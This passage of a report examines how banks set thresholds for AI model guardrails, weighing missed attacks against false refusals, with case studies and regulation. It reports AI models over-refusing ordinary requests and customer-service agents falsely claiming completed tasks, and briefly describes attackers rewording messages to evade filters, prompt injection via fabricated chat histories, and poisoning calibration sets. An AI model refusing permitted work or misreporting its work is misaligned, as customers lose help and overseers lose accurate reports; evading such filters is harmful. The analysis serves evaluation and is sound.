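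Conformal risk control extends this approach to other errors, such as the share of actions that cause harm. *CORA* (2026) applies it to AI agents that operate mobile phone apps. The operator takes *n* past actions with known outcomes, counts how many harmful ones a given threshold would have allowed, adds one, and divides by *n* + 1. It then chooses the most permissive threshold that keeps the result within the limit. Adding one accounts for the next action, whose outcome is still unknown. Because of this added one, a bank that wanted to limit harmful actions to 0.01% of the total would need at least 9,999 examples, even if the threshold allowed none of the harmful ones.

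These limits hold on average across possible calibration sets, and only if future messages resemble the past ones. When Bista and colleagues calibrated one model on legitimate emails from one source and tested it on another, it flagged 2.1%, above the 1% limit. A bank that launches a new product, or whose customers suddenly start asking about a data breach, could see a similar rise.

Some limits on the two errors can't both be met, so a sound procedure should be able to report that no threshold qualifies. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a method for image classifiers, returns "not certified" and accepts no cases when no threshold meets its limit.

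### How many test messages a bank needs

A small test can't show that a false-positive rate is low. If a guardrail flags none of 100 harmless messages, its true rate could still be almost 3%. The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen harmless messages a bank must test to be 95% confident that the rate is below a given limit.

| Limit on the false-positive rate | No messages flagged | One flagged | Five flagged |
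|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 1,050 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 2,100 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 10,500 |

In the first column, for example, a guardrail with a true flagging rate of 1% would have only a 5% chance of flagging none of 300 messages (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

These numbers apply to one threshold that the bank chose before the test. If it tries 20 thresholds on the same messages and keeps the one with the best result, luck will make that result look better than it should. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a formula with a margin of error that holds for every threshold at once. With 1,000 messages, however, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, which is too large to certify a rate of 1%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a more efficient procedure, which tests thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the safest,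 and stops at the first failure. A bank could start with a threshold that blocks almost nothing and lower it step by step until it can no longer certify the false-positive rate.

Checking for false positives takes fairly little work because almost all live messages are harmless. The bank can run the guardrail on a few thousand, and reviewers need to read only the ones it flags. Misses are much harder to check. To be confident that the guardrail misses less than 1% of harmful messages, a bank needs to test it on about 300 of them and find no misses. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, finding that many would mean searching about 300,000 live messages, including the ones the guardrail passed. Most banks would have to write test attacks instead, and good results on those don't guarantee that the guardrail will do as well against real criminals.

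A low overall rate doesn't rule out a high rate for a small group of customers or requests. If a guardrail flags none of the roughly 20 fraud reports in a sample of 1,000, it could still be flagging up to 14% of all fraud reports. Bista and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover subgroups. The bank therefore needs a separate sample of at least 300 for every group it wants to hold to a 1% limit, including each dialect and language, even if the group doesn't have its own threshold.

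The bank may not have 300 examples of rare requests. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate limit and threshold for each kind of detail that AI agents enter when they use software tools. It puts kinds that can't be certified individually into a high-risk group with one shared threshold. A bank could do the same with rare types of account change, though it would treat some of them too strictly.

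The bank has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when to offer a user a hint, and found that the threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate differed more than threefold between them. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines what happens when a developer updates the model underneath a guardrail but keeps the old threshold. It counts the guardrail as damaged if its false positives at least double or fall by at least half. A fall is also a warning sign because the guardrail may now be letting more harmful messages through.

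### Moving the threshold or improving the filter

Unlike a new threshold, a better filter can reduce one error without increasing the other. If the filter in the earlier example caught 95% of harmful messages and flagged only 0.5% of harmless ones, it would miss 50 and wrongly refuse 4,995. It would do at least as well on each error as both the original and the looser setting, so the bank would prefer it whatever each error costs.

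Some changes that developers present as safety improvements mostly make a model refuse more. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing defences on an old model, Llama-2-7B. Both made the model comply with fewer harmful requests, but out of 500 ordinary exam questions, it refused 372 with one defence and 393 with the other, compared with one when it had neither.

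Contrastive refinement is meant to help a model separate harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes. Lu and colleagues found that refusals of both rise together during training. They argue that this happens because the model represents the two in similar ways, so training it to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse the other. Before the usual safety training, they add a stage that uses 250 harmless look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts. This stage adjusts the model's internal activity at a middle layer so that prompts from the same set move closer together and prompts from different sets move apart, with the strongest push on the pairs that are hardest to distinguish.

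The table compares models that had only the ordinary safety training with models that had both stages. The harmless prompts are 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench, a public test, that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered: ordinary | Harmless prompts answered: with refinement | Safe replies to harmful prompts: ordinary | Safe replies to harmful prompts: with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
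| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

The smallest model improved on both measures, which moving a threshold can't achieve. The other two answered far more harmless prompts but gave slightly fewer safe replies, so a small part of their gain may come from a general shift towards answering. The look-alikes alone don't explain the result, because when the researchers simply added them to Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary training, it answered 53% of the harmless prompts instead of 71%.

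Refinement also lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a set of hard science questions from 56% to 51%, and for the two larger models, another AI model picked the refined versions' replies as better in only about 46% of comparisons. All three models are small, and none of the tests came from banking. Still, a supplier could try the same method with pairs of messages from fraud victims and fraudsters, which share the vocabulary that confuses general filters.

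Other researchers improve the guardrail instead of the main model. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* trains a guardrail to build the strongest harmless and harmful readings of a message, then compare them. This could help with a message about laundering that has an innocent explanation. But after training on one public dataset, the guardrail had an F1 score of 88 out of 100 on that dataset and 70 on another, so a bank would have to test it on its own customers' messages.

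Once the filter improves, the bank should set the threshold again. The old one may no longer be the cheapest, and keeping it could waste much of the gain.

### Guessed costs, rare disasters and adaptive attackers

A fair objection is that nobody knows exactly what a refused fee question or a successful attack costs. Existing methods often assume these costs are known, which *MOBA* (2019) lists as a shortcoming of earlier models for deciding when a classifier should abstain. Elkan (2001), summarizing work with Bianca Zadrozny in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, notes that costs differ from case to case and have to be estimated.

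A rough estimate is often enough, however. To choose between the original and looser settings, the bank only needs to know whether a miss costs more or less than about 300 false refusals. If its estimates range from 20 to 100, the looser setting is better across the whole range. If they range from 100 to 1,000, either setting could be better, and the bank needs to research this figure further.

Every threshold implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false refusal, even if the bank has never estimated it. A bank that refuses whenever harm is more likely than not treats the two errors as equally bad. A bank that keeps the original setting instead of the looser one is acting as if a miss were at least 300 times as bad as a false refusal.

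Rare disasters are a more serious problem. Suppose most misses cost £400, but one in 10,000 leads to a £5 million loss. The average cost of a miss is then about £900, and more than half of that comes from an event the bank has probably never seen. With 100 misses a month, such a loss would happen about once every eight years. A bank that estimated costs from last year's incidents would most likely use £400 and set its threshold too high.

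That is a good reason to include extreme losses in c_A, but not to tighten the filter on every request. The £5 million loss can happen only through certain actions, such as large payments or changes to who controls an account. The bank can reduce that risk with payment limits, delays and a second identity check, and keep a lenient threshold for fee questions. Refusals can also cause large losses when they delay urgent help, as the Revolut case suggests.

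Attackers also adapt to the filter, so the miss rate measured on last month's attacks may understate next month's. They can reword a message until its score falls just below the threshold. If they can do this equally easily at two settings, the stricter one stops few extra attacks and still refuses more customers. The stricter setting can still be worthwhile if each failed attempt slows the attacker down or alerts the bank, which can then learn more from repeated attempts than from a single score.

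The limit on false positives is more robust, because it depends only on harmless messages. Bista and colleagues point out that disguising an attack changes how many attacks the system catches, not how many legitimate messages it flags. An attacker could still undermine the limit by getting harmful messages into the set the bank treats as harmless. Those messages would have high scores, so the bank would set its threshold too high. Someone should therefore check that set for harmful messages before each recalibration.

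A wave of attacks also changes the right threshold. If harmful messages rise from 0.1% of traffic to 1%, a bank that had chosen the looser setting might do better with the original one until the wave passes. Similarly, Wang and Rachev conclude that when the automated system becomes less reliable, more cases should go to staff if the extra risk outweighs the extra delay. That works only if the bank has kept some staff capacity free, because more customers will also be trying to report fraud during a wave of attacks.

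## What banks and their suppliers have built

Banks rarely publish the thresholds behind their assistants' refusals, but some have described how their systems work. NatWest's fraud assistant hands difficult conversations to staff. Ryt Bank's assistant asks the customer to approve each payment before sending it. Glia, a US company that supplies banks and credit unions, built its assistants around replies that each institution approves in advance. None of the three appears to have published a false-refusal rate, so outsiders must judge the designs from other figures.

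### Early handoff at NatWest

NatWest's triage agent for suspicious payments runs on models from outside suppliers. The bank tested versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, and it controls them with written instructions instead of retraining them. The instructions cover the agent's role, its manner, the order of its questions and what it must not do. The bank can easily change the agent this way, but it also inherits whatever refusals the supplier trained into the model.

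Amazon's Bedrock service filters incoming messages for harmful and manipulative text, and NatWest adds its own filters for product requests, probing questions and other languages. Another guardrail checks the agent's replies for invented content. A separate handoff agent monitors for reasons to end the automated chat, such as a customer who wants to stop or shows signs of vulnerability. It then directs the customer to a better route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. Atreya and colleagues don't say whether that team receives the conversation so far, so customers may have to explain the problem again.

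In tests, more than 90% of the handoff agent's transfers were necessary (precision), and more than 90% of the necessary transfers took place (recall). At 90% recall, one in ten customers who should reach a specialist stays in the automated chat. The tests relied on set trigger phrases, which a distressed customer may not use.

Precision could be much lower in live use. Suppose half of the test conversations needed a handoff and the agent scored exactly 90% on both measures. It would have transferred 10% of the conversations that didn't need a handoff. If only 5% of live conversations need one, the same agent would correctly transfer 450 of every 10,000 customers and unnecessarily transfer another 950, a precision of 32%. Unnecessary transfers take up staff time, but those customers still get help, so this error is usually less serious than a false refusal.

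NatWest looked for false refusals by including harmless prompts as well as attacks in the test set for its input filters. Testers also posed as malicious customers, for example by inserting a fabricated chat history. The bank then revised the guardrails and replayed the attacks. Atreya and colleagues report that the system allowed relevant accusations and harmless mentions of protected characteristics, such as religion or disability. Fraud victims need to be able to make both. A crude filter might treat a report such as "My carer stole my card" as abuse because it accuses someone.

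Atreya and colleagues don't publish a false-positive rate for the guardrails or say what happens to customers whose messages a guardrail blocks, including those who don't write in English. The missing rate matters more because the system uses Bedrock, whose guardrail flagged about 11% of harmless requests in Kang and colleagues' FINRA test. NatWest's rate could differ, since the bank may well use different settings and its customers send different messages.

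The routing results are also incomplete, because the bank publishes the improvement over its old phone menu but not either system's accuracy. A 30.6% relative gain could mean that accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, or from 70% to 91%. In the first case, the agent would still misclassify about a third of customers.

NatWest also tested whether a language model could grade the conversations. The model agreed with the bank's experts 79% to 92% of the time on criteria such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. The ratings were yes-or-no, so random answers would agree half the time. Banks therefore still need people to read the chats to find customers frustrated by a refusal.

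### Wording a refusal

Santander is unusual in discussing over-refusal publicly. Luis Ibáñez, its Head of Responsible AI, says the bank learned from testing its assistants that avoiding unnecessary refusals requires studying customers' language, context and expectations. The bank gives no refusal rates, so readers can't tell how much this helped.

Santander also wants its assistants to soften refusals as people usually do, by explaining their reasons, suggesting an alternative and protecting the other person's dignity. Research suggests that models don't reliably do this by default. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* tested each of 16 models on 200 harmful prompts, then used another model to label the wording of the replies.

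Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful or illegal, 23% gave no reason, 6% referred to rules the model had to follow, and 1% referred to something it was unable to do. Most refusals therefore met Santander's first principle by giving a reason, but an ethical reason could easily break the third. An assistant that wrongly refuses a scam victim on ethical grounds accuses the victim of wrongdoing.

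Many refusals by a bank's assistant happen because it lacks the authority or access to help. It can give the customer that neutral explanation: "This chat can't recall payments, but the fraud team can, and I'm connecting you now." Questions about money-laundering reports are an exception, because an honest explanation could break the law.

Models did less well on alternatives, offering to help with something else in 55% of refusals and providing other help in 39%. An offer alone may be of little help to a customer with a stolen card. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* also cites two studies of users' reactions. In one, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. In the other, participants viewed unexplained refusals more negatively than replies that gave safe general information.

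The default wording also changes between versions of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was 0% to 4%. Updating the model could therefore make a bank's assistant blunter, unless the bank's own instructions specify the wording.

All 200 prompts were harmful, so models may moralise less when they refuse a harmless one. The researchers also didn't test how users reacted to the replies. Still, the results give banks a reason to write their own refusals for common cases.

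### Customer approval at Ryt Bank

Ryt Bank's assistant had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month when Chua and colleagues described it in 2025. When a customer asks for a payment, the assistant extracts the recipient, bank, account number and amount, and asks for anything missing. It then shows a summary that the customer can approve, decline or edit. Malaysian rules require this step and, for payments above certain limits, a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint.

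The approval step lets the assistant attempt requests it might otherwise have to refuse. If a customer types "pay people I owe", the assistant can ask who and how much, and the customer can correct a misreading before any money moves. Approval gives much less protection against scams, because a deceived customer will approve the payment.

The bank designed the assistant mainly for Malay, English and Chinese. It trained the request classifier on about 100,000 anonymised examples that included typos, informal phrasing and mixed languages, such as "tsfr 200 to bank acc". Such data could prevent many of the errors that dialect speakers experience elsewhere. But Chua and colleagues don't report error rates by language, so it is unclear whether the guardrail flags harmless messages in Malay more often than in English. They also don't mention Tamil, which many Malaysians speak.

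If the bank's documents don't contain an answer, the assistant is instructed not to guess and to suggest the app or the help centre. It doesn't pass the conversation to anyone, so the customer may have to start again. When the guardrail blocks a message, it is instructed to reply without revealing internal policies. This makes the guardrail harder to attack, but a customer it blocks by mistake may not find out what to change.

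Ryt Bank sets limits for invented answers but reports none for false refusals. It tolerates invented content in up to 0.5% of payment conversations and up to 2% of general ones, and its live records showed it in fewer than 1.5% of cases. Given the costs assumed earlier, a 2% chance of a wrong answer is acceptable for a question about branch hours but far too high for one about an early repayment charge, so a single limit for all general questions is probably too strict for some and too lenient for others.

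### Approved answers at Glia

In March, Glia (2026) said it would guarantee by contract to its more than 700 clients that customers will never see an invented answer. The guarantee also covers prompt injection. Justin DiPietro, the company's chief strategy officer, called harm from either "not just improbable, but actually impossible".

In this design, a language model works out what the customer wants, and the system then sends a reply that people have reviewed and approved. Because the model doesn't write anything during the conversation, it can't make up an interest rate. At worst, an attacker who manipulated the model would get the wrong approved reply.

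The guarantee covers false statements but not omissions. Suppose a customer asks whether a student account stays free during a year away from university, and the bank has approved only a general description of student accounts. If the assistant sends that description, the customer gets accurate information but no answer, which is a soft refusal. Glia lets the assistant pass such questions to staff instead, but it doesn't publish how often customers ask something outside the approved answers or what happens when they do.

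The model can also match a question to the wrong reply. Glia says its system understands more than 92% of requests, so it may misread up to 8%. An approved reply that answers a different question or is out of date may not breach the guarantee, because the model didn't invent it.

Scripted assistants have had this problem before. Salesforce's *How BCU Is Transforming Banking Service with Agentforce* describes a US credit union whose old chatbot followed rigid paths and often gave members long articles instead of direct answers. Many ended up asking to speak to staff. Salesforce sells the replacement, so it has reason to emphasise the old system's faults.

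Glia has since loosened its design. Its *Conversational Freedom, Controlled Risk* (July 2026) describes three settings that a bank can choose for each topic. Strict Mode gives the approved reply word for word. Rephrase Mode adapts the wording to the customer's question without adding facts. Compose Mode writes a new reply from bank-approved documents, for questions Glia calls "too varied to script line by line".

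The guarantee against invented answers applies directly only to Strict Mode. In Compose Mode, the model can misread an approved document, so the bank again has to balance wrong answers against refusals. Setting this balance by topic makes sense for the same reason as using several refusal thresholds, which is that wrong answers cost more on some topics than on others. In Glia's example, a bank that tells a customer their mortgage rate is locked for 30 days instead of 15 may have to honour the promise at a loss. A slightly wrong sentence about travel is unlikely to cost nearly as much.

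### What containment figures leave out

Suppliers and banks publish containment or resolution rates more often than refusal rates. Glia's reported containment rates, based on data from 400 institutions, range from 94.8% for balance checks to 41% for account closures. The low figure is partly deliberate, because institutions often want staff to speak to customers who are about to leave. A low containment rate therefore doesn't show that an assistant refuses too much.

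Glia also says that 6.0% of customers reporting fraud and 9.7% of those reporting a lost card asked for a person, and presents this as a sign of trust. The customers who didn't ask could include some the assistant helped, some it transferred without being asked and some who gave up. The published figures don't separate these groups.

An AI agent may tell a customer that it has completed a task when it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents from eight model families handled airline, retail and telecom requests. Such "false successes" made up 44% to 52% of failures where only the agent could act on the customer's account, but only 3% where the simulated customer could check the result.

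None of these agents worked for a bank, and Huyut's banking agents very rarely made this mistake. But a containment rate would count every false success as a success. False successes were uncommon where customers could check, which suggests that a bank can help by showing the card's actual status beside the chat, so that customers can see at once if their card isn't frozen.

The Belgian bank KBC reported in *Kate* (2025) that its assistant, Kate, resolved 70% of customers' questions on its own. Kate had moved to GPT-4.1 the month before. In February, KBC (2026) put the figure for Belgium at 82%. Euromoney's *Awards for Excellence national winners 2026* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 69% and says the rise followed the introduction of new language models. In August, KBC's *Second-quarter result of 1 152 million euros* (2026) reported about 75%, but that is an average across several countries,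 so it doesn't show a decline in Belgium.

A rise from 69% to 82% in the share of questions Kate resolves would be a large improvement if customers agree that their questions were resolved. KBC doesn't explain in these publications how it decides that a question is resolved, so the 82% may include questions from customers who gave up.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia learned that planning staffing around such figures is risky. In 2025 it introduced a voice bot to triage incoming calls, and in late July it announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service roles. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, a claim the staff union disputed.

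The bank reversed the decision in August and admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites an Australian Financial Review report that calls had risen, and that managers had resorted to overtime and put team leaders on the phones. None of these reports links the extra calls to the bot's refusals. But if the cuts had gone ahead, fewer staff would have been left to take the customers the bot passed on.

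Automation can also shorten the wait for staff. Glia's *The #1 Banking AI Platform* reports that its voice assistant fully handled 37% of calls at Service 1st Federal Credit Union and that waiting times fell by 91%. These are the supplier's own figures for a client it chose to feature, so other institutions shouldn't expect the same result.

### Choosing between the strategies

Banks and researchers have tried four main methods of limiting an assistant's errors, and each can turn away legitimate customers in a different way.

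| Strategy | Example | How it can fail a legitimate customer | Published evidence on false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the scope | Glia's Strict Mode | No approved reply fits the question | None |
| Train abstention | FinRAG-12B | The model says "I don't know" when the documents contain the answer | About 6% of questions for a closely related version |
| Add a reviewer | Huyut's simulated bank | The reviewer blocks a permitted action | Over-refusal in 1.4% of episodes, against 1.6% without the reviewer |
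| Hand off early | NatWest's triage agent | The customer waits, or the agent misses the need for a handoff | None, but handoff precision and recall above 90% |

The percentages come from different tests with different denominators, so they don't show which strategy has the lowest refusal rate. The choice of strategy depends more on the type of request.

Approved replies work well for common questions with one correct answer, especially if a mistake would be expensive. But a bank can't write a reply for every dispute or unusual policy question. For these, a model trained to answer from documents, and to abstain when they don't contain the answer, can help more customers, provided the bank keeps the documents up to date and measures both wrong answers and false refusals.

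A reviewer is most useful when the assistant is about to act on an account, but it can't correct a mistake it would make itself. In Huyut's experiment, adding a reviewer raised the share of unauthorised-payment cases that agents handled correctly from 69% to 88%. The share stayed at 67% for customers who wanted to cancel a loan, probably because the reviewer miscounted the days as the agent did. Ordinary software that calculates the deadline would work better. The reviewer also nearly doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

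Early handoff is the best choice for fraud reports and vulnerable customers, as long as staff are available. Under Chow's rule, these cases justify a person's time because a mistake could do serious harm, which is rarely true of questions about branch hours. Early handoff is also a good backup for the other three strategies, since a missing reply, an abstention or a blocked action does much less harm if a person takes over the request.

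A bank can combine all four, but it needs to agree with its supplier on what counts as a failure. Glia's contract makes the supplier responsible for invented replies but leaves unanswered questions to the bank. A bank could ask for a second clause that limits, for each type of request, the share of legitimate customers who get neither a useful answer nor a person. To enforce it, the bank and supplier would have to review a sample of conversations together, including some that the supplier counts as contained.

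## How regulators and legislators have responded

A bank's contract with a supplier protects customers only if the bank chooses to negotiate that protection. Some legislators have instead given customers a right to reach a person, regardless of the contract's terms. Financial regulators have more often set general standards for how firms treat customers or control their models.

### California's 15-minute rule

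From January 1, 2027, businesses with more than $500 million in annual nationwide revenue must let their California customers ask for a human agent. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the requirement, Assembly Bill 1609, in September 2026. The final text (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026) requires a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. Once an agent has answered, the business must also try to keep any further hold to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour.

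Customers can get a person by using a common command, a menu choice or a spoken request, without having to show that they need one or that the chatbot failed. This helps customers whose requests a filter has wrongly blocked, because they don't have to persuade anyone that the refusal was a mistake. But a bank would have to make sure its input filter lets the request for a person through. If a scam victim types "Someone stole my money, get me a human" and the filter blocks the whole message, the assistant may never receive the request for a human.

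The law exempts hospitals, credit bureaus and some telephone and water services, but not banks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Customer service chatbots* (2026), lists the California Bankers Association and California's Credit Unions among the bill's opponents, so lenders evidently expected it to affect them. Most community banks and credit unions are too small to reach the revenue threshold.

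The law may still not apply to every bank or account. It covers only services that customers pay for, so a bank might argue that a current account with no monthly fee doesn't qualify, even if the bank charges for overdrafts. National banks could also argue that federal banking law overrides the state's rule. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the US Supreme Court told lower courts to settle such disputes by comparing the state law with the laws in its earlier cases, which makes the outcome hard to predict.

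Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, though some reports, such as PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), mention only the lower figure. The text doesn't specify how to count violations. A bank with 1,000 failed handoffs could face a maximum penalty of $5,000 if a court treated them all as one violation, or almost $10 million if it counted each separately.

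A business also satisfies the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. A bank with a sensible staffing plan might therefore comply even if some customers wait far longer than 15 minutes. Many bank customers most need a person during an IT outage, but a business does not break the law if an outage prevents it from complying.

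### How California's bill changed

The bill originally required a live representative within five minutes, according to a January announcement by the office of its author, Assemblymember Zbur (2026). The version that business groups opposed in April also limited total hold time to ten minutes, according to a coalition letter led by the California Chamber of Commerce, CalChamber (2026). Legislators later extended the deadline for providing a representative to 15 minutes and required only a good-faith effort to meet it.

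They also dropped a requirement for firms to run a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach an agent. That may matter more for false refusals than the extra ten minutes, because the complaints would have given a bank a record of some of the people its assistant had turned away. One change made the law stricter, as the final version can penalise a single violation, while an earlier version penalised only a "pattern or practice" of violations.

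Opponents objected most to the fixed deadlines. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the five-minute version too rigid. Internet Works, a trade group quoted in the Senate committee's analysis, argued that even 15 minutes would push agents to work quickly instead of solving the problem. It also argued that secure online tools can be safer than a phone call for verifying customers' identities.

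The point about security is partly valid for banks, since fraudsters phone call centres too. But the law doesn't require a bank without a phone line to open one, and an agent can reply in the chat. The concern about speed is stronger. In June, CalChamber asked legislators to clarify whether the live representative had to be able to resolve the problem. The final text defines an agent as a person who provides customer service and doesn't require that person to have authority to fix anything, so a bank could meet the deadline by connecting a fraud victim to someone who can only take a message.

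Internet Works also warned that the bill would discourage useful AI, because a firm that offered a chatbot to a few users could have to provide human support to all its users, even for free services. The final law largely addresses this objection because it excludes free services and requires large businesses to offer access to a person on their phone lines whether or not they have a chatbot.

### New York City's proposal

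In October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules on useless replies as well as access to staff. The rules would apply to any company doing business in the city, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). A firm would commit a deceptive practice if it promised customer service but repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that didn't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong information.

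This would cover some soft refusals, which California's law doesn't address. It could apply when a customer asks three times about a £12 fee and gets the same general paragraph each time, but a single unhelpful reply probably wouldn't be enough.

*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how customers would reach a person under the city's rule. They would take one step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", to join a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody was available or the queue was unreasonably long, the firm could offer one of seven alternatives, including a contact form, an email address or a callback within a stated time. The city would presume that a firm with no such route was breaking the rule unless the firm showed otherwise. The seven alternatives would suit a customer with a question about fees much better than one who has just noticed a theft.

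The proposed fines are small for a bank, at $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. But violators would also owe restitution to the people they harmed, which could cost much more if customers lost money while trying to report fraud. The proposal would also stop firms from using their reliance on technology as a defence to any violation of the laws and rules the department enforces, which is close to the tribunal's reasoning in the Air Canada case.

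The proposal comes closer than California's law to making firms measure false refusals. At least once a year, a firm would have to count how many automated interactions it resolved without a transfer to a person, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would include customers who were refused and tried again within that time, but it would miss anyone who gave up after one attempt. The firm might even include those who gave up in the first count, depending on how it defines "resolved". Brinsa points out that the required logs also wouldn't show whether the person who took over fixed the problem.

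According to Brinsa, the city supports its case with a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbot users got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17% of billing disputes. The survey covered chatbots in general, but the gap is relevant to banks because their customers stand to lose more by abandoning a dispute than by abandoning most other requests.

The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19. The rule's start date depends partly on how many comments the city receives, and firms would then have a transition period. National banks could challenge the rule on the same grounds as California's law.

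### The CFPB's retreat

States and cities have more room to act on customer service because the CFPB has done little about chatbots since its 2023 study. In October 2023, it published an advisory opinion on a law that requires large banks to answer customers' requests for information about their accounts in a timely way. The CFPB said a bank could break that law by making customers deal with a chatbot that didn't understand or adequately answer the request. This position came unusually close to treating a false refusal itself as a violation.

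In August 2024, the agency announced plans for a rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing a single button. It had not issued the rule when its leadership changed in early 2025. That May, it withdrew the advisory opinion along with dozens of other guidance documents. The law on information requests remains in force, but banks no longer have the agency's explanation of how it applies to chatbots.

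Federal efforts to fill the gap have been unsuccessful so far, according to the Senate committee's analysis. It mentions a 2025 proposal by two US senators that would have required contact centres to disclose the use of AI and transfer customers to a US call centre on request.

### The EU right to human intervention

In the European Union, Directive 2023/2673 gives consumers a right to human help specifically for financial services contracts made at a distance, such as through a website or app. EU countries had to apply its rules from June 19, 2026. If a firm uses online tools to explain a product, the consumer has the right to "request and obtain human intervention" before signing the contract. After signing, the right applies only "in justified cases".

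The person must use the same language as the information the firm supplied before the contract. A bank that sells savings accounts in Polish therefore can't meet the duty by transferring Polish speakers to staff who speak only English. California's law has no such language requirement, although the bank with an English-only filter in the earlier example would have to match its customers' languages to help everyone it refuses.

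The directive mainly protects people who are choosing a product. It would help a customer whose assistant refused to explain the difference between two accounts. A customer who reports a stolen card already has a contract, so they would have to show that theirs was a justified case. Theft seems a strong justification, but the directive doesn't define "justified". Where another EU law has its own rules on explaining a product, as for mortgages, those rules apply instead.

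| | California | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force from January 1, 2027 | Proposed | Applies since June 19, 2026 |
| **Firms** | Revenue above $500 million | Any doing business in the city | Sellers of financial services at a distance |
| **When customers can ask** | During regular business hours | During any automated interaction, though the firm may offer an alternative | Before the contract; afterwards in justified cases |
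| **Deadline** | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | None, but the firm gives an estimated wait | None |
| **Useless replies** | Not covered | Deceptive if repeated and unreasonable | Not covered by this right |

### What a right to a person repairs

A right to speak to a person works best when a customer knows the assistant has failed, asks for help while staff are working, and reaches someone who can act. That person can then correct a false refusal without the bank first having to find the cause, whether a filter wrongly flagged the word "laundering" or the search step missed a page.

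The right offers much less protection at night and at weekends. California's law applies during regular business hours, which include ten hours a day for five days or eight hours a day for seven. Those schedules cover 50 or 56 of the 168 hours in a week, so a business that follows one of them can leave customers without access to a person for about two-thirds of the time. The definition also refers to the hours when a business customarily provides customer service. A bank that already staffs a fraud line around the clock might therefore have to offer a person at any hour, but the text is unclear on this.

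Under the appointment option, a customer who asks for a person at 4 p.m. on a Friday could have to wait until 4 p.m. on Monday. Even a 15-minute wait can be expensive during a fraud. In the Revolut case, scammers took £67,000 in the 23 minutes before the customer's message reached the right department. At that average rate, they would have taken about £44,000 in 15 minutes.

The Senate committee's analysis cites a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. But only about 13% of all respondents were willing to wait 11 minutes or more. The survey wasn't about banking, and someone whose money is disappearing would presumably wait longer than someone with a question about a fee. Still, many callers could hang up before an agent answered, even if the bank kept waiting times within the legal limit.

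The right also applies only if the customer asks. Someone who receives a soft refusal may think the bank has dealt with the problem, and someone writing in a second language may not know how to ask for an agent. The law will help customers more if they have the time and confidence to insist.

Suppose a bank's assistant wrongly refuses 1,000 customers in a month, 600 of them while staff are working. If half of those 600 use their right to ask for a person, and 80% of those who ask wait long enough and get help, 240 customers get help. If the assistant instead offered a person to all 600 and 80% of them got help, the total would be 480. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a bank should offer a handoff with every refusal instead of waiting for a request.

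Neither version helps the 400 customers who wrote outside working hours. To help them, the bank would need night staff, fewer false refusals, or an assistant that can take urgent steps, such as freezing a card, without human approval.

### Good outcomes in the UK

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) judges firms more by the results their customers get than by whether they provide a particular channel. Its Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products on sale, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The customer support rules require firms to ensure that customers do not face unreasonable barriers when they make an enquiry, claim, complain or cancel, and that support meets the needs of vulnerable customers.

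These rules don't mention false refusals, but they apply well to them. A bank whose assistant regularly turned away fraud reports without a handoff would struggle to argue that its customers faced no unreasonable barrier. The duty applies day and night, although what counts as reasonable may differ. It applies even if the customer doesn't ask for a person.

The same rules require "appropriate friction", meaning steps that slow customers down enough to protect them. A warning before a large payment to a new recipient can stop a scam, and the FCA wouldn't expect a bank to remove it just because most such payments are legitimate. Under the duty, the bank therefore decides how to weigh misses against false refusals, and the FCA can challenge that decision.

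Firms must also monitor customers' outcomes and check whether some groups get worse outcomes than others. A paired-message audit of dialects and languages would be good evidence for this, unlike a containment rate. But the FCA doesn't prescribe either, so a bank could report on its assistant for years without counting false refusals.

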